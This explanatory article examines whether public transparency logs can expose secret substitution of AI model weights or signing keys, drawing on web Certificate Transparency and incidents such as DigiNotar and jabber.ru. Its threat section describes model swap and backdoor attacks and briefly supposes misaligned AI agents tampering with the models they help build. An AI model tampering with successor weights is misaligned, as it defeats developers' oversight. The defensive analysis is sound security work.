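# Public transparency logs for AI model weights and signing keys: can they expose secret substitution?

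## What is a secret substitution of model weights or signing keys?

A secret substitution is the replacement of an AI model's weights, or of the key used to sign them, without the knowledge of the people who rely on them. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone who can replace them can change what the model writes, recommends or refuses. One proposed defence is a transparency log, a public record where an operator can add entries but nobody can alter or remove them unnoticed. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose false website certificates, and some publishers of software and AI models now record their signatures in them. How much a log can reveal about a substitution depends on when it happens and who carries it out.

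### Files, hashes and signatures

Model weights are stored as ordinary, large files. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) measured open models, whose weights anyone may download. Their sizes ranged from 14 gigabytes for Google's Gemma 2B to about 2,276 gigabytes for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Nobody can check billions of numbers by reading them, and a replacement can have exactly the same size and format as the original.

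A hash function such as SHA-256 reduces a file of any length to a 32-byte fingerprint, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint. For example, the SHA-256 hash of a file that contains only the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba in base-16 digits. Capitalising the first letter changes a single bit of the file, and the hash then begins 185f8db3. Two people can therefore check whether they hold the same model by comparing 32 bytes instead of two terabytes.

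If a download page lists the expected hash, an attacker who controls the page can replace both the file and the hash. Publishers therefore sign the hash with a signing key, a secret number that only they hold, and users check the signature with a matching public key.

A toy version of RSA, one of the standard signature schemes, shows how this works. The file contains the word "hello", and to keep the numbers small, the publisher signs only the first digit of its hash, which is 2. The publisher's secret number is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign, the publisher raises 2 to the power 7, which gives 128, and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature, which is sent with the file. To check it, the user raises 29 to the power 3, which gives 24,389, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2. The user then hashes the file, finds that the first digit is also 2, and accepts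 the file. If someone has swapped in "Hello", the user's hash begins with 1 and the check fails.

Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out the secret number 7. Real RSA keys use numbers of at least 2,048 bits, or over 600 decimal digits, which nobody has publicly factored. Real schemes also sign the whole hash. For a large model, hashing takes nearly all the time. Meiklejohn and colleagues needed about 32 minutes to hash the Llama files on their most powerful machine, while the rest of the verification took about six thousandths of a second.

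The user must still know that 3 and 33 belong to the publisher and not to an impostor. On the web, certificates provide this assurance. A certificate is a signed statement that links a name, such as a web address, to a public key, and the organisation that signs it is a certificate authority. Browsers come with a list of authorities whose signatures they accept. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency*, an account by one of the Google engineers behind web certificate logs, points out that this list holds several hundred authorities, and any of them can vouch for any web address. A site's security therefore depends on the most careless authority on the list, even if the site chose a different one.

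### Five cases

An attacker can make the substitution at several points between training and use, and what a hash or signature can reveal depends on at which point it happens.

1. Someone replaces a file after the publisher has signed it, and everyone who downloads the model gets the replacement. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a "model swap attack" of this kind, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the legitimate one. They recommend recording hashes and signing the weights at each stage of development. An employee with upload rights could make the swap, and so could the hosting provider or a thief with the publisher's password. The last route is not far-fetched: Meiklejohn and colleagues cite the discovery of 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, where some maintainers can change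 hundreds of models each. A signature check would catch the swap, but earlier studies found that fewer than 2% of models on the site used its signing feature.

2. Someone replaces the file for one victim, while everyone else receives the genuine one. The hosting provider is well placed to do this, because it knows which account is asking for the file. A state that controls the victim's network connection could also try. Without the signing key, either of them fails against a victim who checks signatures. If the company itself cooperates, willingly or under a court order, the second file carries a perfectly valid signature. The victim then has nothing to compare it with, since nobody else has seen that file.

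3. Someone steals, misuses or replaces a signing key. A thief who copies the key can sign anything, anywhere. An employee or intruder may leave the key where it is and simply have the publisher's own machines sign a false file. A third route is to leave the real key alone and persuade users to accept a different public key under the publisher's name, which a dishonest, hacked or legally compelled certificate authority can arrange.

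4. Someone alters the weights before the publisher signs them, for instance by training in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Employees who work on training have the most direct access, and the company's leaders can order the change. Outsiders can try to plant material in the training data. Meiklejohn and colleagues found one documented case of interference with a real training run: press reports in October 2024 that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had dismissed an intern for it. The hash and the signature are both correct in this case, because the publisher has signed the altered file.

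5. A remote service runs weights other than those it names. Most people use AI models through a website or an app, so no file ever reaches them. They see a model's name and its answers, and they have nothing to hash. The company that runs the service can make this substitution most easily, whether to save money or for worse reasons. The cloud provider that owns the machines could do it too, as could an employee with the right to deploy models.

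A state can be behind any of the five, usually by recruiting the employee, breaking into the host or compelling the company. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the likeliest attackers on the integrity of AI systems and insiders as moderately likely. These ratings are judgements based on motive and means, and most recorded incidents are cruder, involving leaked passwords and malicious uploads. Two of their observations bear directly on logging. They argue that states hold back partly for fear of being identified, so a tool that only detects tampering can have some deterrent effect. They also single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Their list of attackers includes misaligned AI agents, since a model that helps to build its successor has the opportunity to tamper with it.

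Companies can do a good deal to keep attackers away from model weights. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 security controls against organised criminals and insiders, and RAND's researchers think a company could introduce them within six to 12 months. But these controls operate inside the company, so customers have to take its word that they work, even though the company itself could be making the substitution.

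### Keys that an attacker can compute

Since the start of December 2026, there has been reason to consider that the third case may not require a burglar or a disloyal employee, the attackers who usually come to mind. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December US cybersecurity agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, but said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

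The agencies did not say which systems the discoveries affect, and two specialists read the NSA's advisory differently. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, a family of signature schemes with short keys that includes P-256 and Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The advisory still allows a larger curve and RSA for some purposes, but earlier NSA guidance had already specified both, so Hurst would expect the advisory to include them whether or not there was a new attack. Hurst's cautious reading seems right, and Hurst concedes that the public wording cannot settle the question.

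P-256 is the default signature in Sigstore, the logging system that Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted for AI models. It is also one of the two kinds of signature that the original standard for web certificate logs allows a log to use for its own statements. If the P-256 curve fails, an attacker can calculate the signing key from the public key and make forgeries that pass every check, with no break-in to investigate. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* describes the same danger for digital identity documents. It also reports that NIST, the US standards agency, will retire the older algorithms earlier than planned, though NIST has given no new dates.

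### DigiNotar

The idea of putting signatures on public record grew out of a break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority whose certificates browsers accepted worldwide. According to *Black Tulip* (2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report on its investigation, the intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the part that held the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a dedicated hardware module and activated them with smartcards. Once a key was active, an intruder who controlled the server could use it without copying it.

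DigiNotar found the first 128 false certificates in a routine check on 19 July. It revoked them (declared them invalid), along with others it found over the following days, and by the end of the month it believed it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed a certificate that covered Google's web addresses. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), Fox-IT's interim report, explains that a search could miss this certificate because its serial number did not appear in DigiNotar's records. Through most of August, someone used it to impersonate Google and intercept traffic meant for Google. The first known public sign came from a user in Iran, who posted on a Google forum after the Chrome browser warned about the certificate. Fox-IT counted 298,140 internet addresses that had encountered the false certificate, 95% of them in Iran.

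In terms of the five cases, the attack combined a misused key with a selected group of victims. The signature was genuine, and most of the world never saw the certificate that carried it. Fox-IT eventually identified 531 false certificates but could not confirm that the list was complete. DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and investigators found evidence of tampering, so a log with no sign of misuse was not evidence that none had occurred. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, which for a time prevented people in the Netherlands from clearing customs electronically or buying and selling cars. The company was bankrupt by 20 September.

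Laurie concedes that the authorities deserve some of the blame for breaches like this one, but argues that better behavior by signers cannot be the whole answer because nobody knows how to build a completely secure system. The proposal was to make the signatures public. If browsers accept only certificates that appear in an open log, a false certificate for Google must appear where Google can see it before browsers will accept it. This matters because the false certificate was formally correct, and Google was the party that could tell immediately that it had never requested it. The resulting standard, *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), claims only that logs let the people named in a false certificate find out about it, since an authority can still issue one.

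### The same file, or a harmless one

A log can help to establish that everyone who downloads a model receives the same file, but not that the file is harmless. Discussions of model security often confuse these two claims. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose logging model signatures so that a user can be sure of seeing "the same version as everyone else", but they add that a signature alone does not show what a model does or how its makers produced it. Laurie likewise says that adding an entry to a certificate log involves no judgement on whether the entry is correct.

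A file can be identical for every user and still be harmful. Researchers have found more than a hundred instances of malware on Hugging Face, where anyone could download the same files, and a log would have recorded each one accurately. Weights altered before signing are a similar case, because every user gets the same compromised file. A difference between users' files can also be harmless, as when a company prepares a special version of a model for one hospital.

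Giving all users the same file still offers some protection against harm. A fault that one researcher finds will be in every copy, so a single warning can serve everyone. An attacker who cannot target one victim must also send the altered weights to the people most likely to examine them.

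## How does a public log show that its record has not been altered?

After the DigiNotar break-in, the company's own logs were weak evidence because they were stored on servers that the intruder controlled. A transparency log is also stored on someone's servers, and its operator may be dishonest or hacked. Anyone with a full copy of the log could spot a changed entry, but few people would keep one because certificate logs run to terabytes. The operator could instead publish a single hash of the whole list. Any later change to the list would change the hash, but to check one entry, a user would have to download all the others and recompute the hash.

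Transparency logs avoid this problem with a Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in 1979. The tree also produces one hash for the whole list, but it combines hashes in pairs, so a user can check any entry with a handful of hashes. The entries can be small. In the public log for packages in the Go programming language, each entry holds a package's name, version and hash. A log of AI models can do the same, so a two-terabyte model takes up no more room in it than a small one.

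### A tree of eight entries

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses two-digit numbers. Combining two hashes means multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. A log has eight entries, and the first two have the hashes 14 and 45. These combine to 57, because 3 × 14 + 7 × 45 = 357. The other three pairs combine in the same way, and the four results then combine in pairs until one number is left, the root hash.

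| Level | Hashes, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Root (entries 1–8) | 17 |
| Groups of four | 95, 76 |
| Pairs | 57, 32, 65, 83 |
| Single entries | 14, 45, 81, 27, 64, 39, 51, 90 |

Suppose a user has downloaded a model that should be recorded in entry 6. The user knows the root, 17, and works out the hash of entry 6, which is 39. The log's server sends three more hashes: 64 for entry 5, 83 for entries 7 and 8, and 95 for entries 1 to 4. The user combines 64 and 39 to get 65, then 65 and 83 to get 76, then 95 and 76 to get 17. This matches the root, so the entry is in the log. If someone had given the user a different model, whose entry would have the hash 38, the same steps would have given 70 instead of 17.

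The three hashes are an inclusion proof. Each step doubles the number of entries covered, so a log of n entries needs about log₂(n) hashes, and doubling the log adds one more. Thirty doublings reach just over a billion, so with real hashes of 32 bytes, the proof for a billion-entry log is 960 bytes, whereas a list of all the hashes would fill 32 gigabytes. Logs do reach this scale. *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability* (2024), from the non-profit certificate authority Let's Encrypt, reports that the certificate log it then ran had over 700 million entries.

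### Checking that nothing has changed

An inclusion proof covers the log at one moment, so the operator could still rewrite it later. Suppose the user first saw the log when it had six entries and the root 40, which combines 95 (entries 1 to 4) with 65 (entries 5 and 6). The log now has eight entries and the root 17. To show that the first six entries are still the same, the server sends 95, 65 and 83 (entries 7 and 8). The user combines 95 and 65 to get the old root, 40. The user then combines 65 and 83 to get 76, and 95 and 76 to get the new root, 17. Both roots are therefore computed from the same two numbers for the first six entries.

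This second kind of proof, called a consistency proof, is sometimes even shorter. A user who remembered 95, the root when the log had four entries, would need only 76.

Suppose the operator has secretly edited entry 3, changing its hash from 81 to 82. The first four entries then combine to 16, and the new root is 80. If the server sends 16 for those entries, the user computes the correct new root but gets 3 instead of 40 for the old root. If the server sends 95, the user gets the correct old root but the wrong new one.

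With the toy arithmetic, the operator can still make a false proof pass. The server sends 95 and 65 as before, but 70 in place of 83. The user still gets the correct old root, 40. The user then combines 65 and 70 to get 85, and 95 and 85 to get 80, which is the correct new root. This works because two different pairs, 95 with 85 and 16 with 76, both combine to 80, which cryptographers call a collision. Any false proof that passes must contain a collision, since calculations that start from different entries can only end at the same root if two different inputs give the same output at some step. For SHA-256, the usual hash function in these logs, a brute-force search for a collision would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, and nobody has published a collision.

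### The exact rule

Few logs have a number of entries that divides neatly into pairs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the tree for any size. Browsers still use the first version of the standard, but both versions build the tree in the same way. The hash of a list with one entry, d, is

HASH(0x00 || d),

where || means joining the two pieces of data and 0x00 is a byte with the value 0. For a longer list of n entries, let k be the largest power of two smaller than n. The hash of the list is then

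HASH(0x01 || hash of the first k entries || hash of the remaining n − k entries).

A log of seven entries, for example, splits into groups of four and three, and the group of three splits into two and one. Complete groups are on the left and don't change as the log grows. A consistency proof for a log of n entries needs at most ⌈log₂(n)⌉ + 1 hashes. For a billion entries, that is at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

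The 0 and 1 at the front stop an attacker from hiding one entry inside another. Without them, in a log that accepts any data, an attacker could hash a record of a false model signature, join the result to some other hash and submit those 64 bytes as an entry. Someone reading the log would see only meaningless bytes, but their hash would be the same as the one the tree would contain if the false record and a neighbour were separate entries. The attacker could then give a victim a proof, one hash longer than usual, that the false record was in the log. With the prefixes, this proof fails because the log's software hashes the 64 bytes with a 0 in front, while the victim's software puts a 1 in front. Software that compares the length of a proof with the size of the log would also catch this, but the prefixes work even if a programmer forgets that check.

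### Checkpoints

All of this assumes that the user has the right root hash. The log's operator publishes it in a checkpoint, a short signed text. *Transparency Log Checkpoints*, a specification from the community cryptography project C2SP, defines the format in general use. It requires three lines giving the log's name, the number of entries and the root hash, followed by a signature. The specification's example, for a log of 20,852,163 entries, is about 200 bytes long.

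The specification forbids an operator from signing two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect. Anyone who obtains two such checkpoints can show them to others as evidence, because only someone with the log's signing key could have signed them.

According to Sigsum's designers, a log like theirs, which records signed file hashes, relies on two cryptographic assumptions: nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, and nobody can forge a signature. The user must also have the log's public key beforehand, usually from the browser or other software. An attacker who could also supply the key could set up a separate log, and all its proofs would pass the user's checks.

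The signature is currently the weaker assumption. The *tlog checkpoint* text, an earlier version of the C2SP specification, recommended Ed25519, an elliptic-curve scheme now in doubt. The current version recommends ML-DSA-44, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In *Digital security*, Gongora reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and has been briefed on the AI companies' discoveries, told people to assume that the discoveries affect anything using RSA or elliptic curves. If Prince is right, an attacker could forge a signed checkpoint for a false tree.

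SHA-256 belongs to neither of the families that Prince named. The tree consists only of hashes, so an operator can change the signature scheme without rebuilding the tree. Under the C2SP rules, software ignores signatures it does not recognise, so a checkpoint can carry both an old and a new signature. The new signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, which makes it larger than the inclusion proof. Users whose software accepts the old signature alone remain exposed until they update.

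### Serving the log as files

Certificate logs of the original design keep their entries in a database, and their servers compute each proof on request. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) describes the burden this placed on Let's Encrypt. Six months of entries filled a database of seven to ten terabytes, and the annual cloud bill approached seven figures. People who tried to read a whole log could overload the database, so Let's Encrypt had to limit how fast they could read, which slowed the search for false certificates.

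Valsorda proposed a cheaper format for certificate logs in 2023, borrowing from the Go log. The operator publishes the tree as ordinary files called tiles. Each tile holds up to 256 hashes of 32 bytes, so a full tile takes 8,192 bytes. A full tile covers eight levels of the tree, since 256 is 2⁸, but stores only the lowest. Software calculates the higher levels when it needs them, according to the documentation for one implementation, pkg.go.dev's *tiles* (2026). Each hash in the next layer of tiles summarises one full tile below. Four layers are enough for about 4.3 billion entries.

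Users' software now assembles the proof itself. For an entry in a billion-entry log, it downloads about four tiles, or 32 kilobytes, and sometimes a few more from the growing end of the log. This is over 30 times as much data as the proof alone, but the operator's server only has to hand out files and computes nothing. A full tile never changes, so content delivery networks, which keep copies of popular files around the world, can serve the same one to everybody. Under the old design, each proof was a separate answer that was of little use to anyone but the user who requested it. The change affects only how the data is delivered. Transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs*, an announcement by developers of log software, notes that the hashing and the proofs remain the same.

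The new format also removes a delay. Operators of the original kind of log can answer a submission with a signed promise to add the certificate later, usually within 24 hours, and several important logs have missed that deadline. Tiled certificate logs add the entry before replying.

How much money tiles save is disputed. Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) describes a year-long trial of three tiled logs, in which a single server comfortably handled all the writing for each log. It also cites Valsorda's estimate that a similar log costs about $10,000 a year. *Static Certificate Transparency*, by the certificate search service MerkleMap, rejects the cost comparison with the old kind of log. It calculates that 20 terabytes of database storage costs $27,600 a year at Amazon's list price, and argues that an old-style log should cost at most $200,000 a year in Amazon's cloud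 and under $20,000 on dedicated hardware.

If MerkleMap's last figure is right, much of the saving comes from leaving expensive cloud databases rather than from using tiles. But that calculation is based on storage, and Let's Encrypt's trouble was largely that readers overloaded its database, which static files do solve. Let's Encrypt now runs only tiled logs. There are also early signs that smaller operators can now take part. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* reports that IPng Networks is the first small independent organisation to join, apart from a company connected with Valsorda.

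### False entries and separate histories

Proofs can show that an entry is in the log and has stayed there, but not that it is true. As transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* puts it, "Lies can also be recorded in logs." Someone has to read the entries and be able to recognise a false one, and who can do so depends on what the entries contain. Anyone can check that the Go log never lists two different hashes for the same version of a package. But if a log records that a company signed a certain file, only the company can tell whether it did. For some records, there may be nobody who can check. Blauzvern's *The Architecture of Accountability* gives the example of a person who logs every meal for a nutritionist, with question marks in place of the verifier's name.

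Reading the log also takes much more work than checking a proof. A company that wants to find every signature made in its name must be sure it has missed none, which it cannot learn from an inclusion proof. Because entries are stored in order of arrival, the proof for a search grows in proportion to the log (Hicks, 2023, *SoK*). In practice, the company or someone it trusts must download every entry, because a search page run by the log's operator could leave out a signature.

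Many programs skip even the checks that take little work. *The names tiles Static CT API extension*, a proposal on a mailing list for log developers, reports that two new programs that read certificate logs neither verified the log's signature nor checked that the entries belonged to the signed tree. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) found that none of the major browsers it examined asks for an inclusion proof, partly because the request would tell the log's operator which sites a person visits.

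Even a user who checks everything sees only one version of the log. In the eight-entry example, the operator could keep a second tree, with the root 70, in which entry 6 records the false model with the hash 38. The operator signs both roots, shows 70 to one victim and 17 to everyone else, and then adds the same new entries to both trees. The victim's inclusion and consistency proofs all work, because each new checkpoint extends the last one the victim saw. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, known as a split view, and conclude that users of their standard have to trust the log. The two eight-entry checkpoints, with roots 17 and 70, would expose the operator, but only to someone who sees both. Some logs therefore rely on witnesses, independent parties that countersign a checkpoint only if it extends the last one they saw.

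## How does logging work for web certificates, and what has it caught?

Google opened the first public log for web certificates in March 2013, two years after the DigiNotar break-in. All the major browsers now reject a website's certificate unless at least two logs have accepted it. This requirement makes the system, called Certificate Transparency, the largest working example of a transparency log. People have spotted some false certificates in the logs within days and others only after months.

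### One certificate, from request to alert

A bakery that wants a certificate for its new website asks a certificate authority, such as Let's Encrypt. The authority checks that the bakery controls the web address, typically by having it post a random code there. This check is automatic and doesn't cover who runs the bakery.

Browsers look inside the certificate for evidence that logs have accepted it, but the authority has to submit the certificate to the logs before they can accept it. Nobody can add the evidence later, because the authority's signature covers the whole certificate. The authority therefore makes a pre-certificate first. This has the same contents as the final certificate, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it, so nobody can use it to impersonate the bakery.

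The authority sends the pre-certificate to several logs. Each log's software checks that the pre-certificate comes from a recognised authority, which keeps out junk, and returns a signed certificate timestamp, or SCT. The SCT identifies the log and gives the time, and its signature covers the certificate's contents so that nobody can reuse it for a different certificate. The SCT is in effect a promise by the log's operator to add the certificate to the log within a fixed period, usually 24 hours. The authority copies the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and sends it to the bakery.

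When a customer visits the site, the browser checks the authority's signature and the signatures on the SCTs, using a list of log keys from the browser's maker. It does not contact the logs, so it relies on the log operators to keep their promises.

In the last step, a monitor downloads every new entry from every log and searches for names its customers have registered. If the bakery has signed up with a monitor, it gets an email about the new certificate. The bakery then has to decide whether the certificate is genuine, because a renewal it ordered and one an impostor ordered can look the same to the monitor's software.

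The alert may also come too late. A false certificate works as soon as the authority signs it, but its log entry may not appear until a day later, and the owner still has to read the email.

### What browsers require

The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two SCTs for a certificate that is valid for up to 180 days, and three for a longer one. The SCTs must come from at least two operators, so one dishonest or hacked operator cannot supply them all. At least one of the logs must still be in operation and approved when the browser checks. Treitz found that Firefox, Safari and Brave require the same number of SCTs, and that each browser accepts logs from seven or eight operators. Firefox has enforced the rule only since February 2025 on desktop and November 2025 on Android.

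These rules have gaps, some of them deliberate. Chrome stops requiring SCTs if it has not received a new list of logs for 70 days. Otherwise, an old copy of the browser would eventually reject every site whose SCTs came from newer logs. An attacker who could block a victim's updates for ten weeks could therefore use an unlogged certificate, but a certificate authority that the browser trusts would still have to sign it. A company's administrators can also switch off the check on the machines they manage.

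Most software other than browsers never checks for SCTs, which leaves a wider gap. Chrome's policy doesn't treat issuing a certificate without them as misconduct by the authority, because Chrome will reject the certificate. But the same certificate may work in an email program or a chat app. A separate Chrome rule now addresses this. According to DigiCert, a large certificate authority, Google gave authorities until 15 June 2026 to start recording every pre-certificate and every final certificate in at least one log. The rule binds only the authorities that Chrome accepts, and other companies keep their own lists of accepted authorities.

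### The move to tiled logs

Browser makers also had to change their rules before the new tiled logs, which publish the tree as ordinary files, could replace logs backed by databases. In *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, DeBlasio (2025) announced that Chrome would accept SCTs from tiled logs starting in March 2025. Each certificate still needed one SCT from a log of the original kind, because no tiled log had yet handled the traffic of a major log. Chrome also required tiled logs to publish new entries within a minute. This cut the wait from a day, which is probably the most valuable part of the change for anyone watching for false certificates.

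By November 2025, Chrome had approved tiled logs from three operators, and many of the main monitoring services could read them. DeBlasio (2025) therefore proposed in *Discussion* that Chrome drop its requirement for an old-style log. Chrome's current policy no longer includes that requirement, so an authority can now record a certificate in tiled logs alone.

DeBlasio warned that the change carries a risk for website owners. A monitor that can read only the old format will miss any certificate recorded only in tiled logs. Its customers would get no error message and might assume that all was well. The old logs are also disappearing. Let's Encrypt planned to shut down its own in February 2026 because it had outgrown them. Aas notes that it now issues more certificates in a day than existed in all of 2013.

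### Certificates that carry their own proof

A more radical change, Merkle Tree Certificates, is due in 2027. The authority will add the bakery's details to a public tree along with those of many other sites, and sign only the root rather than each certificate. According to Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026), an authority cannot issue such a certificate without putting it in the tree. The bakery's server will send browsers its details and an inclusion proof, so they can check that the entry is in the tree instead of relying on a promise to add it. Because the proof comes from the website, the browser doesn't have to tell a log which site the user is visiting.

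The main motive is size. A secure connection today typically involves five signatures. The website makes one to show that it holds its key, the authority makes one on the site's certificate and another on the certificate for its own everyday signing key, and the other two are in the SCTs. The server also sends two public keys, its own and the authority's everyday key. With P-256, the signatures and keys add up to a few hundred bytes. The table compares this with ML-DSA-44, a quantum-resistant scheme whose signatures are much longer.

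| Sent by the server, in bytes | Current design, P-256 | Current design, ML-DSA-44 | Merkle Tree Certificate, ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 5 × 64 = 320 | 5 × 2,420 = 12,100 | 2,420 |
| Public keys | 2 × 64 = 128 | 2 × 1,312 = 2,624 | 1,312 |
| Inclusion proof | none | none | up to about 800 |
| Total | 448 | 14,724 | about 4,500 |

Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) reports that messages over 10 kilobytes at the start of a connection would break about 5% of connections on real networks. The middle design would exceed that size, and the last one would stay well below it.

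The last column has no signature from the authority because the browser receives recent roots in advance, through its ordinary updates. Google and Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, are testing this on real connections with 1,000 websites and half the users of a test version of Chrome (Valenta, *MTC experiment early results*). Cloudflare marks a new root every hour for browsers to download, and the roots take up about 10 kilobytes on the user's device. The longest proof so far is 512 bytes, or 16 hashes, enough for a tree of 65,536 certificates. Valenta expects proofs of 700 to 800 bytes for the whole web, or 22 to 25 hashes, enough for between 4 million and 34 million certificates under one root.

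For now, an ordinary certificate backs up every Merkle Tree Certificate in the experiment. Google plans to invite established log operators to issue the first public ones in the first quarter of 2027, and to let other authorities join in the third. Let's Encrypt chose the same design in June 2026, and in November Newsroom America carried its announcement that Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency would put more than €1 million into the work. Cloudflare's *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) announced a new authority that would issue the certificates on a large scale. Zorz (2026) reported in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* that the authority is due to start in early 2027 and has applied to four of the organisations that decide which authorities software should trust. Developers can already prepare. Clements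 (2026) said in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* that Chrome would take applications from test issuers from July 2026.

All these plans predate the US agencies' warning of 2 December about cryptography now in use. If P-256 proves to be broken, an attacker could forge a certificate and its SCTs. Browsers would accept the certificate even though no log contained it, and monitors would not find it. Merkle Tree Certificates would not immediately prevent this, because browsers will keep accepting the older kind for some time. Google plans to let websites require browsers to refuse the older kind, but not until the third quarter of 2027.

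### Symantec's test certificates

The logs' best-known success came in September 2015, when Google found a pre-certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it and said that its staff had created it during an internal test. The pre-certificate was for an Extended Validation certificate, for which the authority also checks the legal identity of the website's owner. Chrome had required authorities to log such certificates since the start of the year, and Google announced its discovery within four days.

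Symantec searched its records and reported 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' permission. Google then searched the logs and within minutes found more that Symantec had not reported. Symantec looked again and found another 164, as well as 2,458 certificates for domains that nobody had registered.

The logs revealed the first certificate and showed that Symantec's first count was incomplete. They could not provide a full count because Chrome did not yet require authorities to log ordinary certificates, so outsiders had to rely on Symantec for the rest. Google required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016 and extended the rule to all authorities in April 2018.

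Google was unusually well placed to catch this because its engineers had designed the system, it ran some of the logs, and it was checking them for certificates that named its own domains.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare also runs certificate logs and a monitor that alerts customers to unexpected certificates. Yet it overlooked twelve false certificates for one of its own best-known services, the public directory at the network address 1.1.1.1. Millions of devices use it to look up the numerical addresses of websites. Anyone who impersonated it could see which sites people were looking up and send them to the wrong ones.

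The issuer was Fina, a Croatian certificate authority. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives the date of each certificate, from 18 February 2024 to 26 August 2025. Fina said it had made them for internal tests and that someone had entered the wrong address. It revoked five within about half an hour. The other seven remained valid for nine days to more than three months.

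A user of the forum Hacker News raised the alarm on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued. Two people reported the problem to Cloudflare through its official channel for security flaws, on 2 and 3 September, but its staff misjudged both reports. Cloudflare took notice only when a message appeared on a public mailing list later on 3 September, about 55 hours after the forum post. That message, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), listed three certificates that were still valid and cited the rules that Fina seemed to have broken. Fina revoked the last of these certificates the next morning.

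Cloudflare blames three failures of its own. Its alert system did not cover certificates for IP addresses. Legitimate certificates for its domain names triggered more alerts than staff could review by hand, and the company had no adequate filter. Because of this volume, it had not turned on alerts for all its domains.

Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used the certificates to intercept traffic, but could not rule it out. An attacker would have needed the matching secret keys, which Fina says never left its systems and have been destroyed. The victim would also have had to be using software that trusted Fina, which included Microsoft's but not Chrome, Firefox, Android or Apple's systems.

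Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky. Fina happened to log the false certificates, but most programs that look up addresses do not require SCTs, so the certificates would have worked in them without appearing in a log.

Within a day or so of Zhang's message, readers had searched the public records and found a suspicious Fina certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle. Others were for addresses that exist only inside private networks, or for names containing spaces, which are not valid web addresses. Anyone with the right query could have found these certificates earlier. Several were obviously wrong even to someone without inside knowledge, unlike the certificates for 1.1.1.1.

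### The interception of jabber.ru

In the third case, someone did use the certificates to intercept messages. Jabber.ru is a Russian chat service whose servers were in Germany with the hosting companies Hetzner and Linode. On 16 October 2023, its administrator got an error that the service's certificate had expired, although every certificate on the server was up to date. *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode* (ValdikSS, 2023) describes what the administrator and several helpers then found. ValdikSS is a pseudonymous anti-censorship researcher, according to The Record.

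The expired certificate was on a machine that someone had placed between the chat server and its users. The machine answered connections in the server's place, decrypted the messages and passed them on. Users saw nothing wrong until the certificate expired, because it was a valid Let's Encrypt certificate for jabber.ru. The investigators found no sign of a break-in on the servers. The traffic was rerouted inside the hosting companies' own networks.

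Nobody searched the certificate logs until then. The logs contained six certificates for jabber.ru and its sister address xmpp.ru that the service had never requested. The first was dated 18 April 2023 and had been in the logs for about six months. The investigators confirmed 90 days of interception, beginning in July, and thought it might have started in April. The interceptors gave themselves away by failing to renew the certificate for jabber.ru, which expired on 16 October, three days after they renewed the one for xmpp.ru.

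ValdikSS had no confirmation but believes that German police ordered the interception and that the two companies had to comply. The alternative, that someone broke into both companies to target one chat service, seems much less likely. There is no sign that Let's Encrypt broke its own rules. It automatically checks whether the applicant controls the address, and anyone who controls a server's network connection can probably pass that check.

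The false certificates were hard to spot because Jabber.ru also got its real ones from Let's Encrypt, so its name appeared in the logs with the same issuer every few months. The false certificates differed slightly, with some leaving out the subdomains that the real ones covered and others combining the two addresses in one certificate. But the only sure test was to compare the logs with the service's own record of the certificates it had requested.

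Other operators drew this lesson. Unredacted, the group behind the chat service XMPP.is, reports in *What we're doing in response to the jabber.ru MITM attack* (2023) that it signed up for Cloudflare's alerts to have two sources of warning. It also publishes the fingerprint of each new certificate its servers obtain, so users can check the certificate themselves. As a preventive measure, ValdikSS also recommends that a domain's owner publish an instruction for authorities to issue the domain's certificates only to one customer account.

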